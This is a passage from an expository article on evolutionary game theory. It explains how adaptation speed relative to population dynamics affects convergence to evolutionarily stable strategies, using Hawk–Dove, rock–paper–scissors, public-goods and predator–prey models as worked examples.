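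Near the ESS, one generation adds two movements to the population's deviation. The cost of ties pulls the population straight back by a fraction e/(3W) of its distance from the ESS. Wins and losses push it sideways, at right angles to the deviation, by 1/(√3W) of that distance. By Pythagoras, the new distance is smaller than the old one if

(1 − e/(3W))² + 1/(3W²) < 1.

Expanding the square and cancelling the 1 on each side leaves (e² + 3)/(9W²) < 2e/(3W), or

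W > (e² + 3)/(6e).

The threshold is 1.08 for e = 0.5, about 5.02 for e = 0.1 and about 50 for e = 0.01. It grows without limit as e approaches zero, so in the standard game, where ties carry no penalty, no value of W makes the equal mixture attracting.

The sideways push causes the overshoot. In continuous time, payoffs change as soon as the frequencies do, so the population can follow a curve around the ESS. With separate generations, everyone in a generation reproduces according to the same payoffs, so the population moves in a straight line until the next generation. A straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. Halving the step halves the inward pull but cuts this outward error to about a quarter, so the inward pull outweighs the error when steps are small enough.

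Suppose e = 0.1 and c = 1, and the population has 40% Rock, 30% Paper and 30% Scissors. Paper does best because Rock is common. In the next generation, Paper rises to 33.2%, Scissors falls to 27.0% and Rock is almost unchanged at 39.8%. Relative entropy rises by about 30%, whereas in continuous time it would have fallen slightly. When deviations are small enough for the formula to be accurate, the distance from the ESS grows by 13.5% a generation.

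Taylor and Jonker's discrete model has c = 1, which makes W equal to 1 − e/3. The stability condition then becomes 3(1 − e)² < 0, which no value of e satisfies, so the ESS is unstable in their model. With separate generations, however, the stability of this ESS depends on the background, and Cressman and Apaloo note that it is attracting when c is large. For e = 0.1, this requires c to exceed 5.05, which means that a win or loss can change an individual's number of offspring by at most about a fifth.

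With e = 0.1, the population approaches the ESS fastest when W is about 10, twice the threshold. Even then, its distance from the ESS shrinks by only 0.17% a generation, so halving that distance takes more than 400 generations. When W is above 10, the steps are so small that the approach slows again.

The steps are also smaller when only part of the population is replaced each season. Suppose that a fraction of individuals die each season, regardless of strategy, and that newborns fill the vacancies in proportion to the offspring each strategy produced. With e = 0.1 and c = 1, the ESS is attracting if fewer than about 19% of individuals are replaced each season and repelling if all of them are, even though the payoffs are the same.

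Some populations settle into a lasting cycle instead of reaching an equilibrium or spiraling out to the edges. Hofbauer and Sigmund give an example from an uneven version of rock–paper–scissors, in which a population with separate generations cycles around a mixture of the strategies. In continuous time, by their stability test, the same mixture would attract every population with all three strategies present.

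### Overshoot with two strategies

When offspring inherit one of two strategies, separate generations do not make the population overshoot the ESS. Let y be the number of Hawks per Dove. If no strategy can have a negative number of offspring, a higher y in one generation never leads to a lower y in the next. Since y stays constant at the ESS, a population with too few Hawks in one generation cannot have too many in the next. With V = 2, C = 4 and c = 1, the gap to the ESS shrinks by about a third each generation.

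Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, prove that this birth model converges for steps of any length in a family of games that includes Hawk–Dove. They compare it with imitation and with a learning rule in which each strategy's share depends exponentially on its accumulated payoff. All three models lead to the same replicator equation as the steps become very short, but imitation and the learning rule can overshoot.

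In both models, individuals respond for a time δ to the payoffs at the start of the step. If the interval between updates is fixed, raising k has the same effect as lengthening δ, so here fast adaptation can prevent a population from settling. For V = 2 and C = 4, each step multiplies a small gap between the population and the ESS by 1 − 0.5δ. The population overshoots the ESS when δ exceeds 2, and when δ exceeds 4, each overshoot near the ESS is larger than the last.

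The effect of longer steps depends on the model and on the ESS. Under imitation, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos find that a population always converges if the ESS share of Hawks is below one third or above two thirds, for any step that keeps the frequencies between 0 and 1. If the share is between about 44% and 56%, long enough steps lead to chaos, in which some populations repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

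Such long steps are hard to justify for imitation. If each individual observes one other per step and copies it with a probability of δ times the payoff gap, δ cannot exceed 1, because the gap in this game can be as large as 1 and a probability cannot be larger than that. With δ at or below 1, the population never overshoots. Instability requires individuals to keep switching based on outdated payoffs.

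The learning rule has no such limit. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) examines learning of this general kind and predicts that a constant step will bring a population as close to an ESS as desired. This can be true only if the step is small enough. With δ = 6 in the same Hawk–Dove game, almost every starting population ends up alternating between about 7% and 93% Hawks, although the ESS is 50%.

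## Mathematical analysis of slow adaptation

When payoffs depend only on frequencies, slow adaptation delays the approach to an ESS but does not prevent it. If payoffs also depend on population size, a slowly adapting population spends most of its time near the size that its current mix of strategies can support. A single equation for the strategy mix can then replace the separate equations for strategy mix and population size. In its solutions, slowly adapting populations often reach an ESS, but they can also die out or stop adapting before reaching one, or move away from a strategy that no rare mutant could displace.

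### Solving the faster equation first

Adaptation is slow when the speed ratio k is small. Over a short period the frequency x then hardly moves, so we can hold it constant and find N*(x), the population size at which the growth rate h(x, N) is zero. Over a long period N keeps up with x, and we can put N*(x) in place of N in the payoff difference g:

dx/dt = k x(1 − x) g(x, N*(x)).

Exchanging the roles of x and N gives the corresponding method for fast adaptation.

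The substitution works only if N*(x) exists, is positive and is attracting, meaning that a slightly smaller population grows and a slightly larger one shrinks. These conditions must hold at every x the population passes through, and the population must start at a size from which it approaches N*(x).

The nest-site game, in which fights between Hawks can kill, meets these conditions for the values used earlier (W = 4, d = ½, m = 2/15). Setting h to zero gives

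1 − N*/K = (x²/2 + 2/15)/(2 − x²).

With N at this level, Hawks do better than Doves when they make up less than one third of the population, worse between one third and 80%, and better again above 80%. A slowly adapting population therefore ends with one third Hawks if fewer than 80% are Hawks when it settles to its supported size, and with all Hawks if more than 80% are. It cannot cycle, because it would have to pass the same x in both directions, and the equation gives only one direction of change at each x.

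The 80% mixture passes the ESS test at its own population size but repels once N responds, because deaths in fights free nest sites. At one third Hawks, this response is weaker. An extra percentage point of Hawks lowers their advantage by 0.0060 if N stays fixed, and the freed nest sites restore only 0.0035, so the mixture still attracts, though less strongly than it would with N fixed.

Near the one-third mixture, the single equation is fairly accurate even under plain inheritance (k = 1). It gives a rate of approach of 0.055k, while the full pair of equations gives 0.052 at k = 1, a difference of only about 5%. Population size N adjusts at a rate of about 1.8, more than thirty times faster. This fits the simulations in which crowded populations moved along the density nullcline at k = 1.

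Raising the background death rate m to 0.6 breaks the first condition. A population of Doves would still fill 70% of the habitat. But Hawks have the advantage at every supported population size, and once they exceed about 97% of the population, no positive population size can be sustained, so selection drives the population extinct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg, 2013) lists such "evolutionary suicide" among the known outcomes of evolution. Population size also responds more slowly as N* approaches zero, so the approximation stops being valid before the population goes extinct.

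### Weak selection

When strategies are inherited, no separate parameter sets the speed of adaptation, but adaptation is still slow if the strategies differ little in their birth and death rates. Gerlee (2022), in *Weak Selection and the Separation of Eco-evo Time Scales using Perturbation Analysis*, starts from this case and derives the two-step method and the size of its error.

Suppose that type i has birth rate (f + εφᵢ)β(N) and death rate (e + εηᵢ)μ(N). The parts f and e are common to all types and may depend on the frequencies, as may φᵢ and ηᵢ, which hold the differences between types. The small number ε measures the strength of selection, and β and μ describe the effect of crowding on everyone's births and deaths. Writing φ̄ and η̄ for population averages, the equations are

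dxᵢ/dt = εxᵢ[(φᵢ − φ̄)β(N) − (ηᵢ − η̄)μ(N)]

dN/dt = N[fβ(N) − eμ(N)] + εN[φ̄β(N) − η̄μ(N)].

Every term in the first equation contains ε, so ε plays the part of k.

Gerlee writes the solution as a power series in ε and keeps the first term. On the short time scale, this means setting ε to zero, so the frequencies stay at their starting values and N changes according to fβ(N) − eμ(N) alone.

For the long time scale, Gerlee measures time in units of 1/ε by defining τ = εt. The left side of the population equation becomes ε dN/dτ, which vanishes to first approximation, leaving fβ(N*) = eμ(N*). This equilibrium attracts if fβ′(N*) < eμ′(N*), that is, if further crowding reduces births relative to deaths. Where several sizes qualify, the starting size determines which one the population approaches. Inserting N* into the frequency equation gives

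dxᵢ/dτ = xᵢ[(φᵢ − φ̄)β(N*) − (ηᵢ − η̄)μ(N*)].

This is a replicator equation in which crowding sets the weights of births and deaths. Since β(N*) equals eμ(N*)/f, the bracket is proportional to (φᵢ − φ̄)/f − (ηᵢ − η̄)/e. A strategy that raises both births and deaths by 1% therefore keeps a constant share of a population whose size has settled, but it would gain share in a growing population, because births there outnumber deaths.

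Gerlee applies the method to a public-goods game. Producers pay a cost to make something that raises everyone's birth rate, and free-riders use it without paying. Let x be the frequency of producers, and suppose that the birth rate before costs and crowding is 1 + x, the death rate is 0.1 and the cost is 0.01. Crowding multiplies births by 1 − N/K, so

dx/dt = −0.01x(1 − x)(1 − N/K)

dN/dt = N[(1 + x − 0.01x)(1 − N/K) − 0.1].

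Free-riding is the ESS at every population size below K. If the population starts at 1% of K with half producers, it comes within 1% of its supported size, 0.93K, in about 6.5 units of time. Producers have by then fallen only to 49.1%. After that, 1 − N/K is close to 0.1/(1 + x), and the long-time equation becomes

dx/dt = −0.001x(1 − x)/(1 + x).

Producers need about another 5,200 units to fall to 1%, while the population shrinks slowly towards 0.90K.

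Near the ESS, a deviation in population size shrinks to 37% of its initial value in 1.1 time units, while a deviation in frequency takes 1,000. The ratio is about nine hundred, rather than the hundred or so that the cost of 0.01 would suggest, because selection in a full habitat acts only through the newborns that survive. Few survive, since a death rate of 0.1 leaves few vacant places.

To cover all times with one formula, Gerlee adds the short-time and long-time solutions and subtracts the value they share where they meet. In numerical comparisons over 2,000 units, the total error of this formula was proportional to the cost when the cost was small. Including the next term of the series in the short-time solution made its error proportional to the square of the cost. However, with that term x and N depend on each other again, so the problem is harder to solve.

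One of Gerlee's examples violates the condition that N* attracts. Prey and predator numbers cycle, and a new type of predator is 5% better at turning prey into offspring. The simple long-time equation still follows the old type's decline well, because a predator's birth rate in this model is proportional to the number of prey. Births balance deaths over a full cycle, so the average birth rate equals the death rate, and the new type's average advantage is about 5% of that rate whatever the size of the cycle. With only one type of predator, each starting point has its own cycle and none attracts its neighbours, so Gerlee's term "limit cycles" is incorrect here. The good fit depends on the proportional birth rate and may not carry over to other predator–prey models.

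Selection can shift between weak and strong as a population evolves. De Gioia (2026), in *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production*, models microbes in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrient and an outflow that removes cells. De Gioia divides the time ecology needs to settle by the time selection needs to change the average nutrient uptake. Like k, this ratio rises with the speed of adaptation. When the ratio is well below 1, the population follows its ecological equilibrium. When it is near 1, ecology and selection have to be solved together. When it is well above 1, the nutrient and the population lag behind the changing mix of strains.

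The ratio depends on how much the strains differ. When the population is at its supported size, De Gioia's formula reduces to the square of the relative spread in uptake rates. A typical difference of 10% from the average gives a ratio of 0.01, and a difference as large as the average itself gives 1. A varied population can therefore adapt quickly at first and more slowly as selection removes the poorer strains, unless mutation replaces the lost variation.

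### Selection that stops before the ESS

Sometimes the population settles and leaves selection nothing to act on. The logistic equation, the standard textbook model of crowding, multiplies the whole growth rate by 1 − N/K. For two types with growth rates r₁ and r₂, this gives

dx/dt = (r₁ − r₂)x(1 − x)(1 − N/K).

The last factor is zero at carrying capacity, so whatever mix the population has on arrival, it keeps.

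Suppose that K is 1,000 and that the population starts with one individual of each type. Crowding slows both types by the same factor, so the number of the first type always equals the number of the second raised to the power r₁/r₂. With growth rates of 1.1 and 1.0, the population fills up at 643 and 357 individuals, so the first type stops at about 64% of the population. With rates of 2 and 1, it stops at about 97%. If the population starts with 100 of each type, it has less room to grow, and rates of 1.1 and 1.0 bring the first type to only 54%.

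Whenever there is room to grow, the ESS is a population made up only of the better type, but the population never reaches it. How close it comes depends on the speed ratio. In the case where the better type's share stopped at 64%, speeding up strategy change tenfold raises that share to 99.7%, and slowing strategy change tenfold lowers it to 51.5%. The difference is permanent, unlike the delays in the public-goods game.

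The halt in selection at carrying capacity is also an artefact of how the model represents crowding. If the factor 1 − N/K applies to both births and deaths, nobody is born or dies in a full habitat. *Evolutionary stability under limited population growth* (Argasinski and Broom, 2017) describes the result as a population of "immortal individuals". *How can we model selectively neutral density dependence in evolutionary games* (Argasinski and Kozłowski, 2008) avoids this by including turnover, the replacement of the dead by newborns. In that model, selection slows as the population approaches its equilibrium size and then continues at a pace set by the death rate.

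The remedy is to let crowding act only on births:

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ[bᵢ(1 − N/K) − dᵢ].

If the two types have birth rates of 1.2 and 1.1 and a shared death rate of 0.1, their growth rates in an empty habitat are again 1.1 and 1.0. The better type still makes up only about 65% of the population when its total size levels off. But it now reaches 99% after roughly another 470 units of time, or 47 average lifetimes.

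Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *The nest site lottery*, examine what selection favours at this stage. If b̄ and d̄ are the average birth and death rates, Nb̄ newborns compete for the Nd̄ places that open up per unit of time, and each survives with probability d̄/b̄. Type i therefore changes in frequency at the per-head rate

bᵢd̄/b̄ − dᵢ,

which is positive if bᵢ/dᵢ exceeds b̄/d̄. The ratio b/d is the average number of newborns an individual produces in its lifetime. In an empty habitat, by contrast, the difference b − d decides which type grows faster.

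The two measures can favour different strategies. Suppose a fast-living type has b = 2.4 and d = 0.4, while a slow-living type has b = 1.1 and d = 0.1. Their growth rates in an empty habitat are 2 and 1. If crowding suppressed all net growth, as in the earlier example, the fast type's share would stop rising at about 97%. With turnover, the fast type still leads during the growth phase but then loses, because it produces 6 newborns per lifetime and the slow type produces 11. The population rises from about 0.83K to 0.91K as the slow type takes over. Turnover can therefore change which strategy wins, as well as allowing selection to finish.

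Argasinski and Broom add that when several strategies share the highest b/d, selection favours the one with the higher death rate, since it fills vacated places faster. In their equation, this advantage ends once the strategies with lower b/d have gone, because the remaining strategies then all have zero growth and their proportions stop changing. The strategy with the higher death rate ends up with a larger share, but need not take over unless disturbances repeatedly thin the population and let it regrow.

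Argasinski and Broom derive the frequency equation by assuming that the strategies are similar enough for population size to settle before the strategy frequencies do. When birth and death rates are constant, the comparison of b/d does not need this assumption, because the type with the highest ratio can keep growing at a population size where all the others decline.

### Rare mutants and small steps

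Adaptive dynamics, a branch of evolutionary theory that developed largely in the 1990s, applies time-scale separation to traits that vary continuously, such as body size. A population settles on one trait value, a rare mutant appears, and the mutant either dies out or replaces the resident before the next mutant appears. The mutant's invasion fitness is its long-run growth rate while it is rare.

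Brännström and colleagues give a simple example. Individuals have birth rate z and pay for it with an extra death rate of 0.1eᶻ, and crowding adds a death rate of cN for everyone. The resident population settles where z − 0.1eᶻ = cN. A mutant with birth rate y then grows at the rate

(y − 0.1eʸ) − (z − 0.1eᶻ).

The slope of this expression at y = z, called the selection gradient, is 1 − 0.1eᶻ. It is positive below z ≈ 2.3 and negative above, so mutants slightly closer to 2.3 than the resident replace it. Once the population is at 2.3, no mutant can invade.

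This trait value has two separate properties. It is an ESS, because rare mutants fail against it. It is also convergence stable, which means that a population approaches it by small successive replacements. A trait value can have either property without the other, as one formula for invasion fitness shows:

(y − z)(Ay + Bz).

Here z is the resident's trait and y is the mutant's, both measured from a point where the selection gradient is zero. A mutant facing residents at zero grows at the rate Ay², so zero is an ESS if A is negative. The selection gradient at z is (A + B)z, which points towards zero if A + B is negative.

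With A = −1 and B = 2, zero is an ESS, so a population there resists invasion, but evolution leads other populations away from it. If the resident is at 0.1, a mutant at 0.11 grows at the rate 0.0009 and a mutant at 0.09 shrinks at the rate 0.0011. Larger mutations do not bring the population closer to zero, because only mutants between 0.1 and 0.2 can invade. Brännström and colleagues expect natural populations to reach such a strategy only rarely.

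With the signs reversed to A = 1 and B = −2, small steps from 0.1 now lead to zero, but every mutant can invade there. Types on opposite sides of zero can also invade each other. For example, a mutant at −0.05 grows at a rate of 0.015 when the resident is at 0.05, and the same is true with their roles exchanged. The population then splits into two coexisting types, a process called evolutionary branching.

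Neither case arose in the Hawk–Dove game with fixed payoffs. A mutant that plays Hawk with probability q among residents that do so with probability p gains (q − p)(V − Cp)/2 over them. This is linear in q, which corresponds to A = 0. At p = V/C all rare mutants do as well as the residents, so the second payoff condition determines whether p is an ESS. That condition, like convergence stability, depends on what happens when the population shifts slightly. Day and Taylor (2003), in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games*, prove that evolutionary stability and convergence stability coincide in every game where an individual's payoff is linear in its own probabilities of playing each strategy.

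Their proof leaves out population size, which matters for the 80% mixture in the nest-site game. Suppose all residents play Hawk with the same probability and N settles between mutations. Once residents fight slightly more than 80% of the time, mutants that fight still more often can invade. So although the mixture is an ESS at its own population size, it is not convergence stable when N responds to the residents' strategy.

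Day and Taylor also connect the two ways of modelling speed. The average of a continuous trait changes at a rate approximately equal to its heritable variance times the selection gradient. For a population of two pure strategies, the variance is x(1 − x), and the rule becomes the replicator equation. Adaptation is slow when the variance is small, even if the gradient is steep.

When mutations are rare, there is a further delay because a mutant with a growth advantage s takes roughly (ln K)/s to grow from one individual to a number comparable to K. For a population of a million and an advantage of 0.01, that is about 1,400 units of time. Successful mutants must arrive less often than this for the assumption of one replacement at a time to hold. In the lecture notes *Stochastic individual-based models* (2026), Bovier and Kraut quote Hans Metz, a founder of the field, who wrote that the assumption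 of a settled population "holds good only rather rarely". He defended it on the grounds that its results are often fair approximations if one does not look too closely. Bovier and Kraut also treat mutations that are only moderately rare, and populations that leave an evolutionarily stable condition by crossing a "fitness valley", a series of mutants that do worse than the resident before one does better.

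### Populations that fluctuate

Many populations never settle to a constant size. Best and Ashby (2023) point out in *How do fluctuating ecological dynamics impact the evolution of hosts and parasites?* that many models of parasite evolution assume constant conditions even though fluctuations are common. Time-scale separation can still work if the fluctuations follow an attracting cycle, in which case the slow equation uses averages over the cycle.

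When the resident population cycles, invasion fitness is the mutant's average growth rate over a cycle. A mutant that grows at a rate of 0.3 for half of each cycle and shrinks at 0.2 for the other half averages 0.05, and can spread. The residents average zero, since they return to the same numbers after each cycle.

The average growth rate generally differs from the growth rate at the average population size. Suppose a predator's intake levels off when prey are plentiful, so that at prey density P it eats at P/(1 + P) of its maximum rate. At a constant density of 1, it eats at half the maximum. If the density instead spends equal times at 0.1 and 1.9, its average is still 1, but the predator's intake averages only 37% of the maximum. A trait that succeeds in steady conditions may therefore fail in fluctuating ones with the same average.

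*Evolutionarily stable strategies in stable and periodically fluctuating populations* (Grunert, Holden and colleagues, 2021) derives ESS conditions for a predator–prey model with this kind of intake. Depending on the model's parameters, the population sizes settle to constant values or to a single attracting cycle. For the parameter values plotted in the paper, they cycle once the prey's carrying capacity exceeds about 1.36. Prey that are harder to catch grow more slowly, and predators that hunt better die sooner. An ESS is a pair of traits, one for each species, such that mutants with slightly different traits die out, whether they appear in one species or both.

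When population sizes are constant, the conditions given by Grunert and colleagues mean that, at the ESS, the predator can maintain itself on less prey than any nearby mutant predator could, and the prey can withstand more predators than any nearby mutant prey could. When population sizes cycle, each species' trait must give a higher average growth rate over the residents' cycle than nearby alternatives. Grunert and colleagues work out an explicit ESS only for constant populations. For cycles, they prove that their conditions are sufficient but leave finding traits that meet them to later work. Because the conditions only test whether the ESS resists mutants, they do not establish that small evolutionary steps would lead to it.

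Grunert and colleagues presented this as an extension of the ESS concept to fluctuating populations. Best and Ashby (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies are well studied in periodically fluctuating populations*, replied that the extension was decades old. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz defined fitness in variable environments in 1992 as the dominant Lyapunov exponent, a long-run average growth rate that also applies to irregular fluctuations. Rand and colleagues gave ESS conditions for any attractor, including chaotic ones, in 1994, and Kisdi and Liu found an attracting ESS in a cycling predator–prey system in 2006. Best and Ashby's objection does not affect the mathematical result, and they welcomed the new conditions as among the few that do not rely on numerical calculation.

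All these criteria treat a mutant population as a small but continuous quantity, whereas a real mutation begins with one individual that may die before reproducing. Billiard, Mian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Mutant invasion in stochastic individual-based models with cyclic resident dynamics* that the average growth rate still determines whether a mutant can invade when populations are large. If the rate is negative, the mutant soon dies out. If it is positive, the mutant has some chance of invading, and a successful invasion takes about ln K divided by the average growth rate.

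The proof is difficult because random births and deaths make the residents run ahead of or behind their expected position in the cycle. This drift does not affect the average over a full cycle. However, a mutant's chance of surviving its first few generations depends on when it appears. In the examples Billiard and colleagues studied, this chance was 2 to 600 times as high at the best moment in the cycle as at the worst. A successful mutant may also change the dynamics it invaded. In their simulations, the oscillations sometimes vanished, sometimes continued on a new cycle and sometimes became chaotic, so the average must be recalculated for the next invasion.

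## Mathematical analysis of fast adaptation

When the speed ratio k is large, we can treat the population size N as constant, find the ESS at that size, x*(N), and put it in place of x in the population's growth rate:

dN/dt = N h(x*(N), N).

Plotting x*(N) against N gives the ESS curve, and a fast-adapting population moves along this curve as it grows or shrinks. As with slow adaptation, this approximation holds only if the faster variable has an attracting state at every value of the slower one.

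### Growth along the ESS curve

In the nest-site game with W = 4 and d = ½, write n for N/K. The ESS is all Hawks up to n = ½. Above that, its share of Hawks is

x*(n) = 4(1 − n)/(3 − 2n).

With a background death rate of m = 2/15, a population on this curve approaches 0.37K if it starts below two thirds of K. If it starts above two thirds of K, it ends at 0.9K with one third Hawks. The starting size decides the outcome under fast adaptation, whatever the starting share of Hawks, as long as both types are present, whereas the share of Hawks decided it under slow adaptation. The boundary in both cases is the repelling joint equilibrium with 80% Hawks at two thirds of K.

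Fast adaptation also slows the population's recovery from a disturbance. If a storm kills some animals in a population at 0.9K and the share of Hawks stays at one third, the shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1.7. But the empty nest sites increase the benefit of fighting, so Hawks become more common, and deaths in fights cancel part of the regrowth. Along the ESS curve, the shortfall therefore shrinks at a rate of only 0.70. The full pair of equations gives 0.65 at k = 100, so the fast approximation is still off by about 7%. The slow approximation was more accurate than that at k = 1. Near this equilibrium the mix settles at a rate of only about 0.13k, so k has to be very large before adaptation is fast in practice.

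Consumers choosing between two food patches provide another ESS curve. Křivan (2010), in *Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging*, assumes that the food recovers quickly compared with changes in consumer numbers. If a share x of the N consumers use patch 1, the payoffs are then r₁(1 − xN/K₁) in patch 1 and r₂(1 − (1 − x)N/K₂) in patch 2, where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers that each patch can support. With r₁ = 2, r₂ = 1 and room for 100 consumers in each patch, everyone should use patch 1 until there are 50 of them. Beyond that, the ESS is the split at which both patches pay equally,

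x*(N) = 1/3 + 100/(3N),

which ecologists call the ideal free distribution. It puts two thirds of the consumers in patch 1 when N is 100, and half of them there when N reaches its equilibrium of 200. Had they all stayed in patch 1, the population would have stopped growing at 100.

Křivan compared the single equation for consumer numbers with a model that also tracks the amount of food. Both reach the same equilibrium, but their paths to it differ more when food and consumers change at similar speeds.

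### How closely a population follows a moving ESS

At any finite speed, a population trails behind the ESS while N is changing. The size of the gap depends on how fast the ESS moves and how fast the population closes in on it. If the gap shrinks at rate r when the ESS stands still, then

dx/dt = r(x* − x).

When the ESS moves steadily at speed v, the gap between the population and the ESS settles at v/r. In the earlier example with a prize worth 6(1 − N/K), each year of growth lowered the ESS by 1.5 percentage points. When about half the population are Hawks, r is 0.5k a year, so the share of Hawks stays about 3 percentage points above the ESS at k = 1 and 0.3 points above it at k = 10.

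Now let the ESS rise and fall regularly, with amplitude A and frequency w, which is 2π divided by the length of a cycle:

x* = x̄ + A sin(wt).

Once the effect of the starting point has died away, the population follows a similar wave, x = x̄ + B sin(wt − φ). Substituting this into the equation gives

B = A/√(1 + (w/r)²) and φ = arctan(w/r).

The population swings less than the ESS and lags behind it by the angle φ, where 360 degrees is a full cycle.

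| r/w | Time to halve a gap, as a share of the cycle | Population's amplitude relative to the ESS | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.995 | 6° |
| 1 | 11% | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.1 | 110% | 0.10 | 84° |

At r/w = 10, the population follows the ESS almost instantly. At r/w = 1, it lags by an eighth of a cycle, and at r/w = 0.1 it stays close to the average ESS. Comparing only the amplitudes can understate the error because it ignores the lag. Even at r/w = 10, where the amplitudes are similar, the gap between the population and the ESS reaches 10% of the ESS's amplitude during each cycle.

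For example, suppose C is 4 and a ten-year weather cycle moves the value of the prize between 1.8 and 2.2. The ESS then moves between 45% and 55% Hawks. At k = 1, the share of Hawks ranges from 46.9% to 53.1% and lags the ESS by 1.4 years. At k = 10, it covers nearly the whole range of the ESS and lags by 0.2 years. At k = 0.1, it stays between 49.6% and 50.4%.

This calculation assumes that something outside the population, such as the weather, moves the ESS. It leaves out feedback, in which the mix of strategies changes the population size, which then moves the ESS. Such feedback can produce cycles even when nothing outside the population changes. The calculation also assumes that the swings are small and that x stays well away from 0 and 1, because r changes with x and becomes very small when one strategy is rare.

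### Predators that fight over prey

Domestic cats are more often aggressive in sparse rural populations than in crowded cities. Partly to explain such differences, Auger, Kooi and colleagues combined the Hawk–Dove game with a predator–prey model in *Bifurcation analysis of a predator–prey model with predators using hawk and dove tactics* (2006). A searching predator may catch prey itself or come across another predator still handling its catch, in which case the two contest the prey as Hawks or Doves. Predators change tactics by imitation.

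The full model has seven equations, one for the prey and six for the predators, which play Hawk or Dove and may be searching for, handling or contesting prey. Auger and colleagues assume that searching, fighting and copying take days, while births and deaths change the populations over weeks. They hold the total numbers of predators and prey constant, find where the fast processes settle, and put the result into the equations for the totals, which reduces the model to two equations.

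The gain in this model is the amount of prey in dispute per unit of time, divided by the number of contesting pairs. Each new contest adds one prey animal and one pair, and pairs leave at a rate γ. When the number of pairs is steady, the gain therefore equals γ, however many predators and prey there are. At the ESS, a share γ/C of the predators are Hawks if the cost C exceeds γ, and all are Hawks otherwise. Neither γ nor C depends on the population sizes, so the ESS curve is flat and the predators follow it easily.

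The game still affects the population sizes. In the standard predator-prey model with a limit on how fast each predator can eat, raising the prey's carrying capacity eventually makes both populations cycle, a result known as the paradox of enrichment. Auger and colleagues set γ to 1 and found that costs close to 1 prevent these cycles. Low and high costs allow them, and near the edges of the stable range the starting population sizes can determine whether the populations cycle or settle.

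Costs near 1 are stabilising, probably because disputed prey then add little to predator growth and predators dispute more of their prey when they are crowded. At the ESS, the average payoff from contests is (1 − C)/2 if C is below 1 and (1 − 1/C)/2 if it is above, so it is zero at C = 1. Auger and colleagues also attribute the stability to interference between predators.

*Modelling the dynamics of traits involved in fighting-predators–prey system* (Kooi, 2015) drops the assumption that searching and fighting are much faster than births and deaths. Predators then also leave contests by dying, which raises the equilibrium gain from γ to γ + μ, where μ is their death rate. With γ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the gain is 1.5, so all predators are Hawks up to a cost of 1.5. At a cost of 2, the ESS has 75% Hawks, compared with 50% in the reduced model, which keeps the assumption. The equilibrium is also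 stable over a wider range of conditions, but the qualitative pattern is otherwise the same in both models.

Kooi also let predators change tactics at a finite rate instead of instantly and obtained nearly the same results. At a steady equilibrium the ESS does not move, so the predators do not lag behind it. When the populations cycle, the gain varies with their sizes, so the ESS moves. With the cost parameter set to 1 and the prey's carrying capacity above about 16.6, fast-adapting predators alternate within each cycle between all Hawks and a mixture. Even then, Kooi found only slight differences between instant and finite-rate changes. The parameter values are illustrative and do not describe a particular species.

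### Mutants in a fast-adapting population

Křivan and Cressman (2009), in *On evolutionary stability in predator–prey models with fast behavioural dynamics*, studied animals whose flexible behaviour maximises their individual fitness at the current population sizes. They concluded that such behaviour need not be evolutionarily stable, because mutants with a different strategy can invade the resident population, although they cannot replace it.

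With two food patches, mutants can persist without taking over. Suppose that 200 consumers are split equally between the patches and that 10 of them are mutants that always stay in patch 1. The flexible residents arrange themselves so that each patch still holds 100 animals, and mutants and residents get the same payoff. The residents can compensate for up to 100 mutants. Beyond that, patch 1 is overcrowded even if all the residents leave it, and the mutants do worse. Comparing payoffs at the original equilibrium would not reveal this limit, because both patches give the same payoff there. Křivan therefore argues that a test of evolutionary stability has to track the numbers of residents, mutants and their food together.

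In cycling populations, the outcome also depends on what mutants can inherit. Kooi compared predators that keep changing their tactics with predator types that each have a fixed share of Hawks. If population sizes are constant, both reach the same share. If population sizes cycle, predators that change tactics keep adjusting, whereas competition between fixed types leads to a single share that no other fixed type can invade. Invasion in a fluctuating population depends on long-run averages, which are therefore not interchangeable with the ESS at each moment.

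### Two ESSs at the same population size

The nest-site game has only one ESS at each population size, so its ESS curve is unambiguous. In *Behavioral refuges and predator–prey coexistence*, Křivan (2013) analyses prey that can have more than one ESS at some population sizes. The prey can feed in the open, where predators hunt, or hide in a refuge, where they are safe but grow more slowly. A predator needs time to handle each catch, so an animal in the open is safer when many others are there too.

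Let D be the growth advantage of the open over the refuge when there are no predators, λ the predators' search rate, h the handling time, R the number of prey and P the number of predators. If a share u of the prey is in the open, predation lowers their growth rate by λP/(1 + hλuR). With D = 1, λ = 1, h = 0.2 and R = 5, this loss is P/(1 + u). Suppose P is 1.5. If all the other prey hide, an animal in the open loses 1.5, which is more than the advantage of 1, so hiding is better. If all the prey are in the open, each loses only 0.75, so staying there is better. Both behaviours are therefore ESSs. The equilibrium between them, with half of the prey in the open, is not an ESS.

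In this example there are two ESSs whenever P is between 1 and 2. As predators increase, prey that began in the open stay there until P reaches 2 and then move into the refuge. As predators decline, the prey stay hidden until P falls to 1. At P = 1.5 the prey are in the open while P is rising and in the refuge while it is falling, which is called hysteresis. The current numbers of predators and prey do not determine which ESS the prey follow in this range.

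The single equation for population size does not apply during a jump from one ESS to the other, even if it works well before and after. In Křivan's model, the share of prey in the open moves towards the current best response at a rate of k times the remaining distance. After the best response switches, the share covers half the distance in 0.69 time units at k = 1 and 0.07 at k = 10. In simulations with k = 10, the prey followed the best response closely, but this did not always help the two species coexist. When prey could also multiply inside the refuge, faster switching led to larger population swings, and the stable cycle existed only for intermediate values of k.

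### Evolving prey and missing ESSs

Inherited traits can also change much faster than population sizes. In 2010 Michael Cortez and Stephen Ellner analysed a predator–prey model in which one species evolves this quickly. If the prey evolve, their level of defence stays at equilibrium for the current population sizes, leaving one equation for prey numbers and one for predator numbers.

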